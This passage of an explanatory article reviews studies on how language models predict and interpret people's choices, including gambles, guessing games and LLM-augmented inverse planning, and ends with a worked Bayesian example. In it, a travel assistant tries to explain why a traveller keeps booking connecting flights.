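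Reasoning made the models somewhat better at predicting which gamble more people would choose, but it also made most models' forecasts too extreme. For example, if 70% of people take a gamble, a forecast of 100% gets the majority choice right but is off by 30 percentage points. The average squared error rose with reasoning for three of the four models tested with and without it. When GPT-4o made the choices itself, as if it were a participant, the result was similar. Its choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value and 0.61 with people's choices.

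The wording of the prompts probably contributed. The prompts gave the person's goal as maximising the dollars received, which excludes anyone who would give up a little money to avoid risk. In a further test, Liu and colleagues replaced the person with a monkey, and GPT-4o predicted less rational choices. These predictions matched real people's choices better (0.63) than its predictions for men and women of various ages did (0.53 to 0.55).

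### Interpreting what people chose

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues described choices to the models and asked what each choice revealed about the chooser. They took the task from a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, in which people ranked 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. Taking a bag with only a black sweet over a bag of four other colours is strong evidence of liking black, while taking the only bag on offer is no evidence. In another version, the bags held electric shocks instead of sweets, so a larger bag was worse.

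The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation with people's of 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks after reasoning, and 0.65 and 0.51 without it. People's rankings were very close to those of a Bayesian observer who assumes that choosers are roughly rational, with correlations of up to 0.98 for sweets and 0.93 for shocks.

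A model can therefore predict people's choices badly and still interpret them much as other people do. Correct predictions require knowing how people really choose, including their errors, while interpreting a choice as people would only requires sharing their assumptions about choosers. Like the models, people tend to assume that others are more rational than they really are. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people expected others to be less swayed by risk than they really were. The team did not ask people to predict choices on the same gambles, so people might have made some of the same errors as the models.

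The match in interpretation is also less complete than 0.97 suggests, because a ranking shows which choices are stronger evidence but not how strong that evidence is. In the walking example, the same detour was much stronger evidence of an errand for an observer who assumed a higher β. A language model could rank choices just as people do and still be far too confident in what it infers from each one. The task also showed the observer every available option, so it did not test whether a model would think of a hidden constraint.

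### Do newer models still expect too much of people?

These models date from 2024, and a limited search found no repeat of either test on models from 2026. In late 2025, news reports said that language models also overestimate how well people reason in strategic games. The reports were based on *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), in which five models played 16 versions of a guessing game that researchers had already run with people.

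In one version, 18 players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to half the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average is about 50, and a good guess is about 25. If the others all work this out and guess 25, a good guess is about 12, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. In another version, the target is two thirds of the average. The models played each version 50 times against opponents described as undergraduates. The table gives their average guesses and, in brackets, the average the other players would need for that guess to hit the target exactly.

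| Player | Half the average | Two thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 12.7 (26) | 16.2 (25) |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 (42) | 22.0 (34) |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 (40) | 22.2 (34) |
| Gemini Flash | 9.2 (19) | 14.9 (23) |
| Llama | 2.0 (4) | 2.8 (4) |
| Real students | 27.1 | 36.7 |

Every model guessed lower than the students. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says this is because the models expect people to be more logical than they are, and that they often lose as a result. But a low guess can be a good one. When the students averaged 27, the best guess was about 13, almost exactly what Claude Sonnet chose. If the two GPT models were trying to win this version, they expected the students to average 40 or more, so they underestimated the students. Llama did badly overestimate its opponents, and in the two-thirds version all five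 models expected lower numbers than the students chose.

The guesses are harder to interpret because the prompt told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model could therefore have been trying to beat a group of students or to answer as one of them would. The guesses were good play if the models were trying to win, but all were too low if the models were imitating students, which would mean they misjudged how people play.

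The models also adjusted their guesses to their opponents. In the half-the-average game, Claude Sonnet's guesses averaged 5.4 against people who score well on a test of reflective thinking and 21.0 against people who score badly. A few words about the person can therefore change whatever level of rationality it assumes, unlike a fixed setting such as β.

More reasoning doesn't always lead models to the clever answer. When only two people play the number-choosing game, the lower number always wins, so choosing zero can't lose, yet the models failed to identify this strategy. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) held tournaments of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide their forces among several battlefields. People did better than language models, whose strategies were simpler and more stereotyped.

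Other recent work concerns the models' own choices. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that the differences between people and models in standard games have persisted in newer models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a standard theory of risky choice fitted GPT-5.1's choices between explicitly described gambles almost perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.67 for people. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) finds that models' choices are consistent with maximising utility but arise differently from people's. These results make it plausible that newer models still predict that people will choose more consistently than they do. They don't establish this, because a model that chooses rationally could still predict that people won't.

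### Letting Bayes' rule weigh the model's suggestions

Inverse planning states its assumptions openly but needs someone to list the hypotheses, while a language model can suggest hypotheses for almost any situation but may weigh them badly. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, combine the two:

1. The language model proposes hypotheses about what the actor prefers, and either it or the researchers give each a prior probability.
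2. At each step, it receives a description of the actor's situation, including what the actor can see.
3. For each hypothesis in turn, it works out what such an actor would probably do next and gives every possible action a probability.
4. When the actor moves, an ordinary calculation with Bayes' rule updates the hypotheses, and the process repeats from the second step.

In the first test, a person looking for lunch can see that a Chinese restaurant is open but walks on towards a Japanese one. When the person gets close enough to see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, they return to the Chinese one, ignoring an open Mexican one. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. The hybrid, using GPT-4o and 20 hypotheses, gave this explanation a probability of 48%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1%, or 12% when it followed steps similar to the hybrid's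 in a single answer. Two other methods, which prompted the model to reason or reflect repeatedly, increasingly favoured the explanation that the person preferred the food at the Chinese restaurant, where the walk ended.

When the Japanese restaurant was open, the same walk made little sense. The hybrid then moved 42% of its probability to three hypotheses that allow for weak or inconsistent preferences, including that the person chooses at random. GPT-4o on its own gave those three 13%. The hypotheses thus included noise, but only as a general habit of choosing at random, not as a single mistake.

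The hybrid also did better on 300 scenarios about people searching for objects in a flat. It identified the person's goal 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. Almost all the improvement came from questions that didn't involve a false belief, especially those in which the person had just learned something new, where accuracy rose from 2.7% to 80.4%. When the person had a false belief, the hybrid was right 46.6% of the time and GPT-4 alone 42.7%, both far below people's 76.7%.

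The test most like the travel assistant's problem involves Carol, who wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice and has watched her choose four meals. For three of those meals, Alice ate something she didn't especially like because she was ill or little else was available. The hybrid assigned a total of 37% probability to two of Alice's true preferences, Thai and Indian food. GPT-4o alone assigned them 5%, and 62% to a preference for plain or comforting food. This treated a constraint as a goal, even though the description mentioned the constraint.

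This was a single invented story, and Carol knew the circumstances of each meal, so the hybrid did not have to discover the constraint. The observer in the restaurant tests also knew which restaurants were closed. The hybrid's results show that a language model can make better use of a known constraint, but not that it would infer that a hidden one exists.

The hybrid's calculation also depends on the language model's probabilities from the third step. If the model overestimates how consistent people are, as in Liu and colleagues' gambles, the hybrid will mistake slips for preferences even if its arithmetic is correct, like any observer that overestimates β. Gelpí and colleagues found that exact arithmetic mainly helped weaker models. With GPT-4o, using the formula instead of the model for the final calculation made no measurable difference on average.

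### A robot that guesses its partner's goal

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a robot arm. A person and the robot take turns placing nine coloured pieces. Each has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's. The robot starts with four candidates for the person's picture and gives each a probability of 25%. For each candidate, a language model suggests moves a person with that picture would plausibly make. The model then compares these moves with the person's real ones, and the robot uses the result in place of a likelihood.

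Five graduate students built a structure with this robot, with the same robot without goal inference, and with a robot trained by reinforcement learning. Everyone finished with the first two robots. The task took an average of 5.2 steps with goal inference and 6.4 without it, but with only five people, this difference could easily be due to chance. Only one person finished with the third robot, and the other four gave up in frustration. The students trusted the robot slightly more with goal inference (84.9 compared with 81.1). The average probability of the correct picture rose with each update, but there were only two updates per task.

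All four of the robot's hypotheses are goals. A separate program checks that each piece the robot plans to place would fit and have support, but the robot doesn't consider such constraints as alternative explanations for the person's moves. It also has no hypothesis that the person made a slip, so a piece in the wrong place can count as evidence for the wrong picture. The robot can talk with its partner and ask for clarification, but Mangalindan and colleagues leave making it ask whenever it is unsure of the goal to future work.

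### Constraint, preference or slip?

A limited search found no experiment in which a language model must choose whether an unseen constraint, a preference or a slip explains the same action. The closest experiments compare personal causes with situational ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for the fundamental attribution error that has a model explain a controversial action twice, once as the person who did it and once as an onlooker. The model shows the most bias if it attributes the action to circumstances when answering as the person and to character when answering as the onlooker.

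In *Talent or Luck?* (2025), small Llama models tended to attribute people's results, especially failures, to luck or task difficulty, while a larger one favoured causes within the person. If this holds generally, more capable models may be more likely to overlook constraints. But the three models came from different releases, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) reports that three open models became less biased when the prompt included the user's goal and the context of the message, though this requires someone to know both already.

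Research on personal assistants mostly assumes there is a preference to find. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, defines implicit preferences as those inferred from patterns of behaviour or cues in the context. The instructions for writing test conversations in *Know It, Act on It* (2026) require the user's behaviour to reveal a preference that an attentive reader could work out. A model can't fail such a test by mistaking a constraint for a preference, because every conversation is written to reveal a preference.

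*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) comes closer to the travel assistant's problem. It tests whether a model given several of a user's preferences can identify which should affect its answer to a particular request, but it takes the preferences themselves as given. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), models could generally uncover hidden preferences through conversation, though their success varied considerably between tasks. Another language model played the user in these conversations, and real users may be less patient or less clear about what they want.

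### Three indirect flights

The travel assistant could treat its problem as the hybrids do, but add constraints and errors to the list of possible explanations. Suppose all three of the woman's trips were for work. Her employer may have a fare limit that rules out direct flights, she may like to break up the journey, or she may keep overlooking the direct flights because the booking site lists them last. The third explanation is a systematic error because the site's layout is the same every time. For comparison, an ordinary traveller books a connection on one trip in ten. The priors and chances below are invented.

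| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a connection per trip | After three connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare limit | 0.15 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Likes connections | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Overlooks direct flights | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary traveller | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

An assistant that considered only the second and fourth explanations would be 99.5% sure that she likes connections.

A holiday would be more informative than another work trip, because the fare limit wouldn't apply. If she flew direct on holiday, the probability of a fare limit would rise to 0.86. If she changed planes again, it would fall to 0.10, and the probability that she likes connections would rise to 0.64. The assistant can make this comparison only if it knows which trips were for work, and a list of bookings may not include that.

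After the three work trips, the right suggestion depends on what she is booking. For a fourth work trip, a connection suits her if she has a fare limit or likes connections, and the probability of this is 0.83. For a holiday, a connection suits her only if she likes connections, so a direct flight is the better guess, with a 0.65 probability of being right. An assistant that has stored "likes connecting flights" will offer her a connection for both trips.

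The assistant could also ask her. If her answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile for the work trip when a wrong booking would bother her more than about six times as much as the question, and for the holiday when it would bother her more than about three times as much. Asking only whether she wants a connection again for work wouldn't help, because she will say yes whether she likes connections or has a fare limit. Asking why she booked connections, or whether she would do the same if she were paying, would distinguish between these explanations.
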